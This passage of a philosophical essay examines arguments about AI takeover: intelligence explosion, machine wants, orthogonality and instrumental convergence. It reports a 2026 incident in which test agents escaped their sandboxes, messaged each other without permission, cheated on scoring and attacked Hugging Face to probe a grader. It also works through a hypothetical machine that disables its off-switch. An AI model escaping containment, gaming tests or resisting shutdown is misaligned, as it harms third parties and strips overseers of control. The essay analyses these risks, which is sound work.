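The equation treats intelligence as a number, which Pinker thinks is a mistake. He argued about this in the autumn of 2026 with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. On 20 September Alexander challenged him to a public debate about the danger from AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) compared the challenge to a duel, declined it, and set out his arguments in writing instead.

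Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will overtake people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. By his account, Pinker has doubted since 2019 that the models would get much further, and has been wrong each time. In 2022 they were arguing about models that couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more, which the next generation could do. Pinker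 has conceded part of this, admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*).

Alexander also cites statistical evidence that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. Among AI models, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

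This is good evidence against the idea that AI systems merely collect unrelated skills. But it comes from existing models, most of which developers improved in the same way, with more data and computing power. If a larger budget makes a model better at everything, test scores will rise and fall together whether or not there is a single underlying ability. Chalmers, who takes *g* seriously, mentions the statistician Cosma Shalizi's argument that it is an artefact even in humans, and warns that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

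Alexander's best reply draws on a 2017 mock paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines could never be larger than humans, because "larger" has no single meaning. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake is long but not tall. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any measure. Similarly, he argues, a machine could be so far ahead in every respect that people could see it was more intelligent without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence. He accepts that current systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects continued progress to make them better even at their weakest subjects.

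That answers Pinker's objection to superintelligence fairly well, but it is less useful for defending an intelligence explosion. We can say that a ship is bigger than a person just by ranking them, but we need a unit of measurement to say that growth is exponential. Notes from the Circus makes this complaint about a well-known comparison of successive GPT models with a preschool child, a primary-school child and a clever high-school student. Nothing shows that these stages of child development are evenly spaced on a scale.

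A badly chosen unit can make ordinary progress look like a singularity. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score rises steadily until it reaches 1, which stands for perfect play. If someone measures its intelligence as 1/(1 − score), the number goes to infinity as the program becomes perfect. A change of unit can also remove a singularity. In the equation with a = 2, I goes to infinity in year ten, but 1 − 1/I rises by exactly 0.1 every year, so its graph is a straight line. Whether a is greater than 1 therefore depends on what I measures.

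Definitions of intelligence differ in what they measure. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* compares Bostrom's working definition, skill at finding means to an end, with the AI researcher François Chollet's, efficiency in learning new skills. A system with enormous training might do very well by the first and poorly by the second. Even Hutter and Legg's single number depends on how they weight each environment, and they give more weight to simpler ones.

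Chalmers foresaw the difficulty and offered a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It starts with a particular ability, such as programming. If people can create systems that are better at it than they are, and systems that are better at it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it, then the ability will explode unless something prevents it. Any other ability will also explode if a large enough increase in the first always brings some increase in the second. Chalmers finds this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

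On this reading, Pinker's objection contains two claims that Alexander's reply does not refute. An explosion in programming ability might not give a machine the other abilities it would need to defeat people, such as skill in politics or war. And if knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment, the time experiments take is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. These claims don't show that an explosion is impossible, but they make it harder to argue that a machine superb at improving its own code would become one that can do anything. Pinker returned to the dispute in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, where he noted that he had already been sceptical about such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

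### AI systems that work on AI

Walsh argued that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, and he considered this a particularly strong objection to the intelligence explosion. People can learn chess or French, but they find it much harder to improve their ability to learn, and average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century. He added that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech but had not improved deep learning itself, and that human researchers had made every improvement to the algorithms.

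People are a doubtful guide to whether machine intelligence can grow explosively, because they can't edit or copy their own brains or try out a thousand variants overnight, as engineers can with a program. A machine also doesn't have to alter itself. It can design a separate successor, as human researchers do, and in that case the skill that must improve for an explosion to happen is AI research.

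Walsh's observation about the algorithms is also out of date. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests keep the ones that work. AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used frequently in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve itself used Gemini models, an AI system had helped to improve the process that produces its successors, which is the kind of feedback Good described. But a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described limited the gain. The calculation took up roughly a twentieth of the total training time, so that time fell by only 1 per cent.

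In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also reports his warning that people might lose control of a system "1,000 times smarter" than they are. Wang knows what his company is building, and his call for the industry to change course isn't obviously marketing. But he is describing models that don't exist yet, and he doesn't say what "1,000 times smarter" would mean.

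The most striking recent claims are about mathematics. Alexander writes that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Wang was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's Claude model. Common Dreams describes that proof as unverified. Even if both claims are right, mathematics is close to the best case for rapid progress, because a mathematician doesn't have to build a laboratory or wait for an experiment. AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers, but the largest are expensive and take months, so even a machine that produced good ideas very quickly would still need time to test them.

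For the same reason, the share of AI research that machines do can be a misleading measure of how much faster the research goes. If machines did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, progress would be ten times as fast. At 99 per cent it would be a hundred times as fast, so automating those further 9 percentage points would add more speed than automating the first 90. These figures hold only if the machines' work is as good as the work it replaces and nobody has to spend time checking it. Even a single tenfold increase, with no explosion afterwards, would fit ten years of progress at the old pace into one.

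## Whether a machine must be conscious or have real wants to be dangerous

Rapid improvement alone would not make machines turn against people. Premise 3 of the shared argument is that machines will also act on goals of their own. Searle and Bishop both reject this premise because they think a computer can't want anything.

### Searle on malicious machines

In October 2014, The New York Review of Books published *What Your Computer Can't Know*, Searle's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and of *The 4th Revolution*, a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi about information technology. Searle, who died in September 2025, according to Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), saw no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing people "all by themselves". MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from Yudkowsky's institute, quotes the main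 passages. They amount to this argument:

1. To set out on its own to destroy humanity, a machine would need a real motive.
2. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Therefore no computer will set out on its own to destroy humanity.

Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but argued that the motive would then be the programmer's. He agreed that a machine only has to behave in the right way to fly a plane or win at chess, but he thought a malicious superintelligence would be frightening only if its malice were real.

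He even denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had literally played chess. He argued that Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that a knight was threatening his queen, while Deep Blue was conscious of nothing.

The Chinese room supports only a weaker version of step 3. Replying to the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, Searle stressed that he had not shown that "a computer can't be conscious". A computer's circuits might make it conscious even if its program doesn't. There is no particular reason to think they do, but that is a judgement about hardware that the thought experiment doesn't establish.

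Bishop argues that when a robot without understanding or consciousness seems to pursue a goal, it merely reflects its designer's desire. He says such a robot can't form goals of its own, and asks why it would try to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had explicitly programmed it to.

### What "wanting" can mean

Searle and Bishop rely on a demanding idea of what it is to want something. The word "want" can mean at least three things.

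*Felt desire* is an experience, such as thirst, and so requires phenomenal consciousness.

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. A woman's desire to become a judge, for example, is about a job she doesn't have yet. She still has that desire in dreamless sleep, when she feels nothing.

*Steering* is behaviour that reliably leads to a particular outcome even when circumstances change. An observer can test for it without knowing what goes on inside the system.

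Searle thought a state could be a real desire only if its owner could become conscious of it, as a sleeping person can when she wakes up. Someone who rejects this link between intentionality and consciousness can attribute beliefs and desires to an unconscious machine.

A thermostat, a chess engine and a present-day AI agent differ in how well they meet these three standards:

| System | Felt desire | Intentionality | Steering |
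|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Only as a figure of speech | Towards one reading, by one means |
| Chess engine | Almost certainly not | Disputed | By countless routes, but only on the board |
| AI agent | Disputed | Disputed, with a better case for it | By means that nobody listed in advance, though unreliably |

A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when its sensor reads below that and off when it reads above. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold, and the thermostat cannot correct this. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle quoted him in 1980 to show how far the computational theory had gone wrong. In a later exchange with Floridi in The New York Review of Books, Searle argued that the information in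 a temperature gauge exists only for the people who use it. This seems right for a thermostat, because the sensor and the switch explain everything it does.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, compares huge numbers of possible continuations and picks the most promising move. If its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. Nobody could work out its next move by thinking about its circuits, but anyone who knows chess can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing. It is therefore useful to say that Stockfish wants to win. Searle would still call this only a way of talking. New Savanna (2017), a blog, quotes a passage of his 2014 review in which he argues that computation itself exists only relative to an observer. Either way, Stockfish only chooses chess moves, so it will do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

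An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or searching the web, and uses the results to choose its next action. The user may specify only an outcome and leave the agent to work out the steps.

It is harder to settle whether the agent's internal states are about anything. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) argues that current models lack *grounding*, the learned connections between words, senses and actions. People know chocolate by its taste and smell as well as by what others say about it, while a language model learns the word mainly from how it is used with other words. VanRullen thinks consciousness requires grounding but leaves open whether understanding or intelligence does. He also notes that some researchers think patterns of words are enough for understanding the world.

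Researchers also disagree about whether such systems can feel desire. According to VanRullen, Hinton claims that current language models are undoubtedly conscious, while some theories of consciousness imply that no program on conventional hardware could be.

### Harm without malice

Bostrom had already answered Searle in the book under review. As MIRI points out, he calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning it leaves open whether the machine has felt experiences. In a note he disagrees with Searle and says he thinks a machine could have true intentionality, but adds that the question seems irrelevant to his concerns. Searle's review mentions neither passage. Bostrom's paperclip maker needs only a tendency to choose whatever actions lead to more paperclips, not a real motive in Searle's sense.

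In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues against Searle that the danger of a machine lies in its behaviour. He points out that Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, though it presumably wasn't worried that they might want to hurt pedestrians. The Hedgehog Review (2014) accepts Searle's claim that computers have no psychological reality, but objects that what they do still matters.

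Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explains how a machine could do harm without wanting to. In a passage quoted by MIRI, he considers a system that maximises a quantity depending on only some of the things it controls. Such a system will often push everything else to an extreme. Suppose a machine divides 100 megawatts of electricity between a factory and a hospital, and its goal is to maximise the factory's output. If the factory gets *x* megawatts and the hospital *y*, then

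*x* + *y* = 100

and output rises with *x*. The best solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. The hospital goes dark although the goal doesn't mention it. A machine that hated hospitals would do the same.

Software that isn't conscious and has no wants has already caused harm, though on a smaller scale than the doomsday predictions describe. In 2012, defective trading programs at Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades and cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

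One of Bishop's examples counts against his claim that a machine's apparent goals merely reflect its designer's longings. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two sellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, cost $23,698,655.93. This can happen when each program sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's, because both prices rise without limit if the product of the two multiples is greater than 1. Neither seller can have longed for a price that no customer would pay.

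Bishop tells the story to illustrate what he calls "artificial stupidity". He worries that robot armies on both sides of the Korean border could escalate a minor incident in the same way, perhaps into a nuclear war. So he thinks a machine can be dangerous without wants, though it would need them to subjugate people deliberately.

Premise 3 requires only that a machine have goals its makers didn't intend, not wants in the sense Searle and Bishop have in mind. Searle's objection is strongest against predictions that depend on malice, such as de Garis's prediction that artilects might despise people. But artilects that only behaved as if they despised people would be just as deadly.

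The two pricing programs behind the runaway price followed a simple rule, and the sellers could correct it as soon as they noticed. To take permanent control of the world, however, a machine would have to keep steering towards the same outcome while people tried to stop it, and find new methods whenever the old ones failed.

### Whether wanting matters for prediction

*Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay published by The Hinternet in November 2025, accuses people who fear AI of a "motte-and-bailey retreat", which means falling back from a bold claim to a safer one when challenged. According to the essay, they first claim that AI systems will probably develop malign intentions, then fall back on the claim that it makes no difference whether the systems do.

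The essay mainly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares, who ask in their book whether Stockfish wants to win and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." In response, the essay argues that whether a machine is conscious or wants anything matters "predictively". It acknowledges that Yudkowsky has never promoted the idea that machines are about to awaken, but argues that much of the book makes sense only if they will.

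According to the essay, this retreat took place over roughly the previous two years. That is hard to reconcile with older predictions. Bostrom took the supposedly safer position in 2014. In 1997, Warwick granted that machines "may never be conscious in the way humans are" but still expected them to become more intelligent than people and take control.

A chess player who desperately wants to win might bribe the referee or drug her opponent, but the chess program Stockfish won't do either, however strong it becomes. Someone who knew only that both reliably win at chess couldn't predict this difference. The doomsday predictions depend on a machine more like the desperate player.

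The player can take account of the world outside the game and use it to reach her goal. This ability can be described without mentioning feeling, but perhaps only a conscious being can have it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whom MIRI answers alongside Searle, thought that people who feared AI had underestimated how hard it would be to build "sentient volitional intelligence". MIRI concedes that a machine might need human-like consciousness to match people at planning or understanding other minds.

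VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy" and considers it an exception to his general view that intelligence, not consciousness, makes AI dangerous. He imagines using a magic wand to make an existing AI system conscious. The system would be no more capable than before, and he finds it hard to see how that could bring about the end of the world. To readers who think today's systems are already conscious, he replies that their own survival shows conscious AI doesn't immediately lead to human extinction.

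Suppose conscious supremacy is true, so that only conscious beings can plan well enough to take over the world. If computers can be conscious, they could still be dangerous. To rule out a takeover by computers, Searle and Bishop would therefore have to show both that computers can't be conscious and that this kind of planning requires consciousness.

Searle's own Chinese room argument makes the second claim hard for him to defend. If a system can behave exactly as if it understood Chinese without understanding any, a system might also behave exactly as if it wanted power without wanting anything. The two claims become harder to maintain together as computers do more long-range planning.

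Consciousness might also make machines safer. VanRullen discusses the suggestion that a conscious machine could feel empathy and so be less inclined to hurt people. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who calls computers without this capacity "sociopaths". VanRullen thinks consciousness is necessary for empathy but not sufficient. On this view, a machine that wants things only as Stockfish does might be more dangerous than one that can suffer.

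### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of the isolated computers meant to contain them and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag.

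OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the makers of ExploitGym had by mistake included software that nobody could break into in the required way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

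The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. But from reading about ExploitGym, they had concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had found the flags in the intended way, and they spent days trying to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, though early reports, such as one in Fortune (2026), described the attack as a search for answers to the test. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

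There is no sign of malice. OpenAI said so early on, and it had an obvious interest in saying it. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, also said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It found that the model mainly responsible had attempted complex cheating more often as its training went on, and that the training had reinforced these attempts.

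The incident answers part of Bishop's question. No engineer programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did so because it looked like a step towards something that training had rewarded. This was harmful behaviour that nobody intended or asked for, though it wasn't subjugation.

It also shows much more flexible steering than Stockfish's. The agents divided up the work, and one assigned tasks to hundreds of others. When a method failed, they tried another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the group. Anyone who thinks only conscious beings can pursue a goal like this has to conclude that the agents were conscious, which Searle and Bishop would hardly accept. They could still say that taking over the world would require much better planning, since the agents got in one another's way and never achieved their main aim.

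The agents' mistake about the scoring program is some evidence of intentionality. They were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, so an explanation of what they did has to mention what they took to be true. A thermostat's behavior, by contrast, can be explained by the temperature at its sensor. A defender of Searle could reply that the agents were processing text about a check, and that the text meant something only to human readers. But it would be very difficult to predict what the agents would do next without treating the text as being about the check.

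The agents' goals were less stable than a determined person's. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". In later tests, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. These findings suggest that the agents' goals depended heavily on their instructions and on the other agents around them.

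We can learn almost nothing about felt desire from the incident. When one agent discovered the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its private reasoning. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often use such words when they make surprising discoveries, so the words are weaker evidence of excitement in a model than in a person. VanRullen makes a similar point about models that call themselves "I", which their training encourages whether or not they are conscious.

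METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe those systems as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it noted any omission important to its conclusions. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

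## Whether greater intelligence leads to domination or extermination

A machine can have goals nobody intended and still leave people alone. Premise 4 of the shared argument is that such goals will lead machines to displace or kill humans, and premise 5 is that humans will be unable to stop them. The simplest case for both is a comparison with animals.

### Warwick's analogy

Warwick made the comparison in 1997. Set out in steps, his argument is:

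1. Humans dominate other animals.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent, since many animals are stronger or faster.
3. Therefore anything more intelligent than humans will dominate humans.
4. Machines will become more intelligent than humans.
5. Therefore machines will dominate humans.

Step 3 generalises from a single case. It also assumes that intelligence is enough to put a species in charge, but steps 1 and 2 show at most that humans needed intelligence to take charge.

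They needed other things too. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent. Even at that age, the children were far better than chimpanzees at learning from others.

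An adult without other people's knowledge can be helpless. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people also ate, but probably didn't prepare it safely. Technology also depends on accumulated knowledge. The essay *When Machines Improve Machines* describes human ingenuity as only one component in a large system of tools that produces new tools. Even Anders Sandberg, in a remark that Eden quotes in support of the singularity, credits humanity's lead over the other apes to a small gain in problem-solving "and group coordination".

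This weakens the prediction that a single brilliant machine would dominate everyone, but it is less reassuring about many machines. Programs can cooperate, and a copy of a program starts with everything the original has learned. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 already divided up their work.

Motives are a bigger gap in the analogy. Humans hunt animals, farm them and clear their habitats because natural selection made humans get hungry and cold and want land and status. An equally intelligent species that lived on sunlight and didn't care about territory might have left the mammoths alone. Intelligence explains how humans were able to dominate other animals, but not why they did, and Warwick gives no reason why a machine would have a similar motive. He also compares humans with the dinosaurs, which had their "moment of glory and departed", although nothing more intelligent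 drove the dinosaurs out.

### From malevolence to indifference

Later writers mostly stopped attributing human motives to machines. According to Eden, nearly all careful accounts of the singularity reject the robot uprising seen in films, because expecting a machine to become hostile spontaneously is anthropomorphic. He concludes that the risk comes from machines' indifference.

Humans have wiped out other species out of indifference rather than hatred. When Polynesians settled New Zealand around 1300, they hunted the moa, a large flightless bird, to extinction within about two centuries. Haast's eagle, which lived on moa, died out as well.

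Chalmers thinks that if a very powerful machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about whether humans exist, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run, because the machine would have no reason to spare them whenever they were in the way. If it valued all conscious or intelligent life equally, he considers their chances unclear at best.

The likely outcome also changes if the machines are indifferent rather than malevolent. Warwick predicted slavery, but an indifferent machine with no use for people is more likely to push them aside or ignore them. Chalmers lists extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration as the four possible outcomes for humans living alongside superintelligent machines. In isolation, people and machines would have little to do with each other, perhaps because the machines had moved into a virtual world. To rule out isolation, a doomsday writer has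 to explain why indifferent machines would come into conflict with people.

### The two theses

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous unless its makers took special care. It would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these would help it play more and better chess. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in almost any sufficiently advanced system whose makers didn't explicitly counteract them.

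Bostrom separated the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and used both in *Superintelligence* two years later.

According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal. It is a claim about what is possible, and doesn't imply that engineers are as likely to build a paperclip maker as a machine that cares about people.

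The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that attaining certain means would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. Bostrom lists five:

- survival;
- keeping one's present goals;
- becoming more intelligent;
- better technology;
- resources.

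A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it will make fewer of them if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why a machine that doesn't care about people would still come into conflict with them.

### From an orchid to a disabled switch

Suppose a machine looks after an orchid, and its only goal is for the orchid to be alive in a year. If the machine runs all year, the orchid has a 95 per cent chance of surviving. There is a 10 per cent chance that the owners will switch the machine off, in which case the orchid's chance falls to 60 per cent. If the machine leaves the switch alone, the orchid's overall chance is

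0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

If the machine disables the switch, the chance is 0.95. So it disables the switch, and the owners lose control of it because of a pot plant. This result depends on five assumptions:

1. A machine clever enough to do this can care about nothing except the orchid. This is an application of the orthogonality thesis.
2. The machine always picks the action that gives the orchid the best chance, however small the gain.
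3. It knows about the switch and is able to disable it.
4. The owners won't find out and respond.
5. Nothing else in its goals counts against disabling the switch.

Small changes to the last two reverse the result. If there is a one-in-five chance that the owners will catch the machine and switch it off for good, the orchid's chance after sabotage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88, which is worse than leaving the switch alone. Sabotage is also worse if the machine's makers have taught it to count any interference with the switch as a loss of five percentage points, since 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

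Extermination requires three more assumptions:

6. People still threaten the orchid, or use something it needs, after the machine has disabled the switch.
7. Killing them would help the orchid more than the attempt would endanger it.
8. The machine is capable of killing them.

Assumption 7 is hard to believe if the goal is to protect a single orchid, because starting a war with humanity would be a poor way to protect it. The assumption becomes more plausible if the goal is to have as many orchids as possible, since every field and city could then be used to grow them, or if the machine is so powerful that such a war carries hardly any risk. The argument is therefore strongest when the machine has an open-ended goal and overwhelming power, which is the kind of case Bostrom chose.

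### Pinker on the will to power

Pinker thinks people who expect machines to take over confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In remarks quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls it a fallacy that intelligence implies "a will to power". The two traits happen to occur together in *Homo sapiens*, but he sees no reason why they should in a machine.

This is a very good objection to Warwick, whose analogy needs the link that Pinker denies, but it is much weaker against Bostrom. If intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants, an intelligent machine needn't want power or human flourishing. Pinker's point is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom then argues that the machine would seek power as a means, as the orchid machine does when it disables the switch, and Pinker's objection doesn't address that step. Readers made this complaint on the Alignment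 Forum in a discussion called *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*. One of them quoted Pinker's phrase about a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination" and replied that Pinker seemed not to have understood the argument.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on the dispute, summarises Alexander as answering that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended. On this view, nobody has to give the machine an urge to dominate, because some other unintended goal could make power useful to it. This is a fair reply to Pinker's point about evolution, but it still needs the second thesis to show that an unintended goal would be dangerous.

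Some critics go further and say that fear of AI is a projection of the fearful person's own character. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), an earlier essay by Alexander that was not a reply to Pinker, parodies this kind of argument by applying it to black holes. In the parody, superstar physicists drain money from the humanities and so imagine stars that suck up everything around them. Black holes exist anyway, so a resemblance between a theory and its authors doesn't show whether the theory is true. But Pinker also gives a reason to doubt that machines would share human motives, and the parody doesn't address it.

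Pinker's other argument concerns the paperclip maker. In his open letter, he stands by his description of most doomsday scenarios as "preposterous" and mentions this one first. He told ArtsJournal's readers that a system pursuing one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and give it power.

The first half of this argument confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. Bostrom's machine understands that people don't want to become paperclips, and it uses that knowledge to predict how they will resist. The second half, that developers wouldn't put a badly designed machine in charge of anything important, is more serious. However, Pinker has since lost some confidence in the developers. According to IT之家, he admits that he didn't foresee how recklessly AI companies would release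 their products. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control.

### Whether the two theses fit together

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first premise needs *general intelligence*, the full range of human intellectual abilities, which includes thinking about which goals to have. The second needs *instrumental intelligence*, which only finds means to given goals.

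If the two premises use different notions of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow. If both use general intelligence, Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis is false, because a being that can reflect on its goals could notice that filling the world with paperclips is pointless. If both use instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would outwit humanity, because it couldn't step outside the task it was working on. They accept that such a machine could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

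A defender of the argument can use the instrumental notion of intelligence throughout. Designing weapons, persuading voters, hiding a plan and improving software are all matters of finding means to ends. Predicting people requires understanding how they reason about right and wrong, but a swindler can understand his victim's conscience without being troubled by his own. So the disagreement is about whether overpowering humanity involves any task that a machine could do only by questioning its own goals. Müller and Cannon don't identify a clear example of such a task.

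The defender may also be able to use the general notion, since a machine could reflect on a goal and still keep it. A machine considering whether to stop caring about paperclips would need some standard for deciding, and if its only standard were the number of paperclips, it would keep caring about them. Anyone who thinks it would decide otherwise must believe that reason itself supplies a better standard.

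Immanuel Kant believed that a fully rational being is fully moral. If he was right, and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" with it. David Hume believed that an agent can be perfectly rational and have any values at all, a view Chalmers associates with the orthogonality thesis. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

Chalmers also sees a disadvantage in Kant's view. If intelligence changes values, makers will find it harder to pass on the values they chose, because a sufficiently intelligent machine may reject them. A supremely moral machine also might not favour humanity. Chalmers mentions the view that the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. If that view is right, replacing humans with superior machines could be objectively good. People who want to survive would need the machine's morality to favour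 their survival.

In *Godseed*, the AI researcher Eray Özkural (2014) argues that more intelligence helps agents to understand the world, including ethics, and so to form better goals. He adds that selfishness is irrational, because species that cooperate do better than any individual alone. Industrial robots have already killed people in accidents, and he thinks only a highly intelligent robot could react quickly enough to save a life.

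The point about accidents is right, since a robot that doesn't notice a worker can't avoid him. But a better understanding of ethics helps only a machine that already cares about acting well, as the swindler shows. The benefits of cooperation also depend on what the partner can offer, which is why people trade with each other but don't bargain with chickens. Chalmers makes a similar reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it is more important for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers answers that a much more powerful system with different values would have little reason to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

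Özkural's paper also gives some reason to doubt his confidence. He considers goals that sound benevolent, such as maximising wisdom or the number of free minds, and finds that such goals may be quite risky.

### Machines that only answer questions

Özkural's best objection is that an intelligent machine needn't be an agent. A program can learn from examples which mushrooms are edible and then classify new ones. It has no goal beyond giving the correct answer, and it does nothing until someone asks. He says he is working on a general artificial intelligence of this passive kind. He thinks AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, is only one way to describe intelligence and has misled writers who expect every intelligent machine to act on its own. He calls the belief that an intelligent machine must resemble a person the "anthropomorphic AI fallacy".

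If he is right, premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 1. People could have machines of superhuman intelligence without giving them power to act. Özkural dismisses the worry that a politician might ask such a machine how to win an election and receive a plan that ends humanity. The plan would indeed have no effect without a politician willing to carry it out, but one who didn't understand it might carry it out anyway.

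Chalmers agrees that a machine without goals of its own might be safer, at least in responsible hands, and he sees a case for building such machines first. But he thinks this arrangement would be unstable, because sooner or later somebody would build machines that do have their own goals. Companies already sell such machines as agents, because customers want them to finish a job. Alexander observes that the models that score best on other tests also tend to be better at acting as agents and carrying out long tasks. Özkural has described a safer way to build intelligent machines, but this doesn't refute Chalmers's warning, because the existence of a safer design doesn't show that people will stick to it.

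Agents can pursue a goal in different ways. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that the kind of goal-directedness businesses pay for may not be the kind that leads to "a zealous drive to control the universe". An assistant that books a flight and then stops is useful, and taking over the airline to secure the booking would not make it more useful. In the orchid example, such an assistant would not satisfy assumption 2.

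### Whether useful power is power sought

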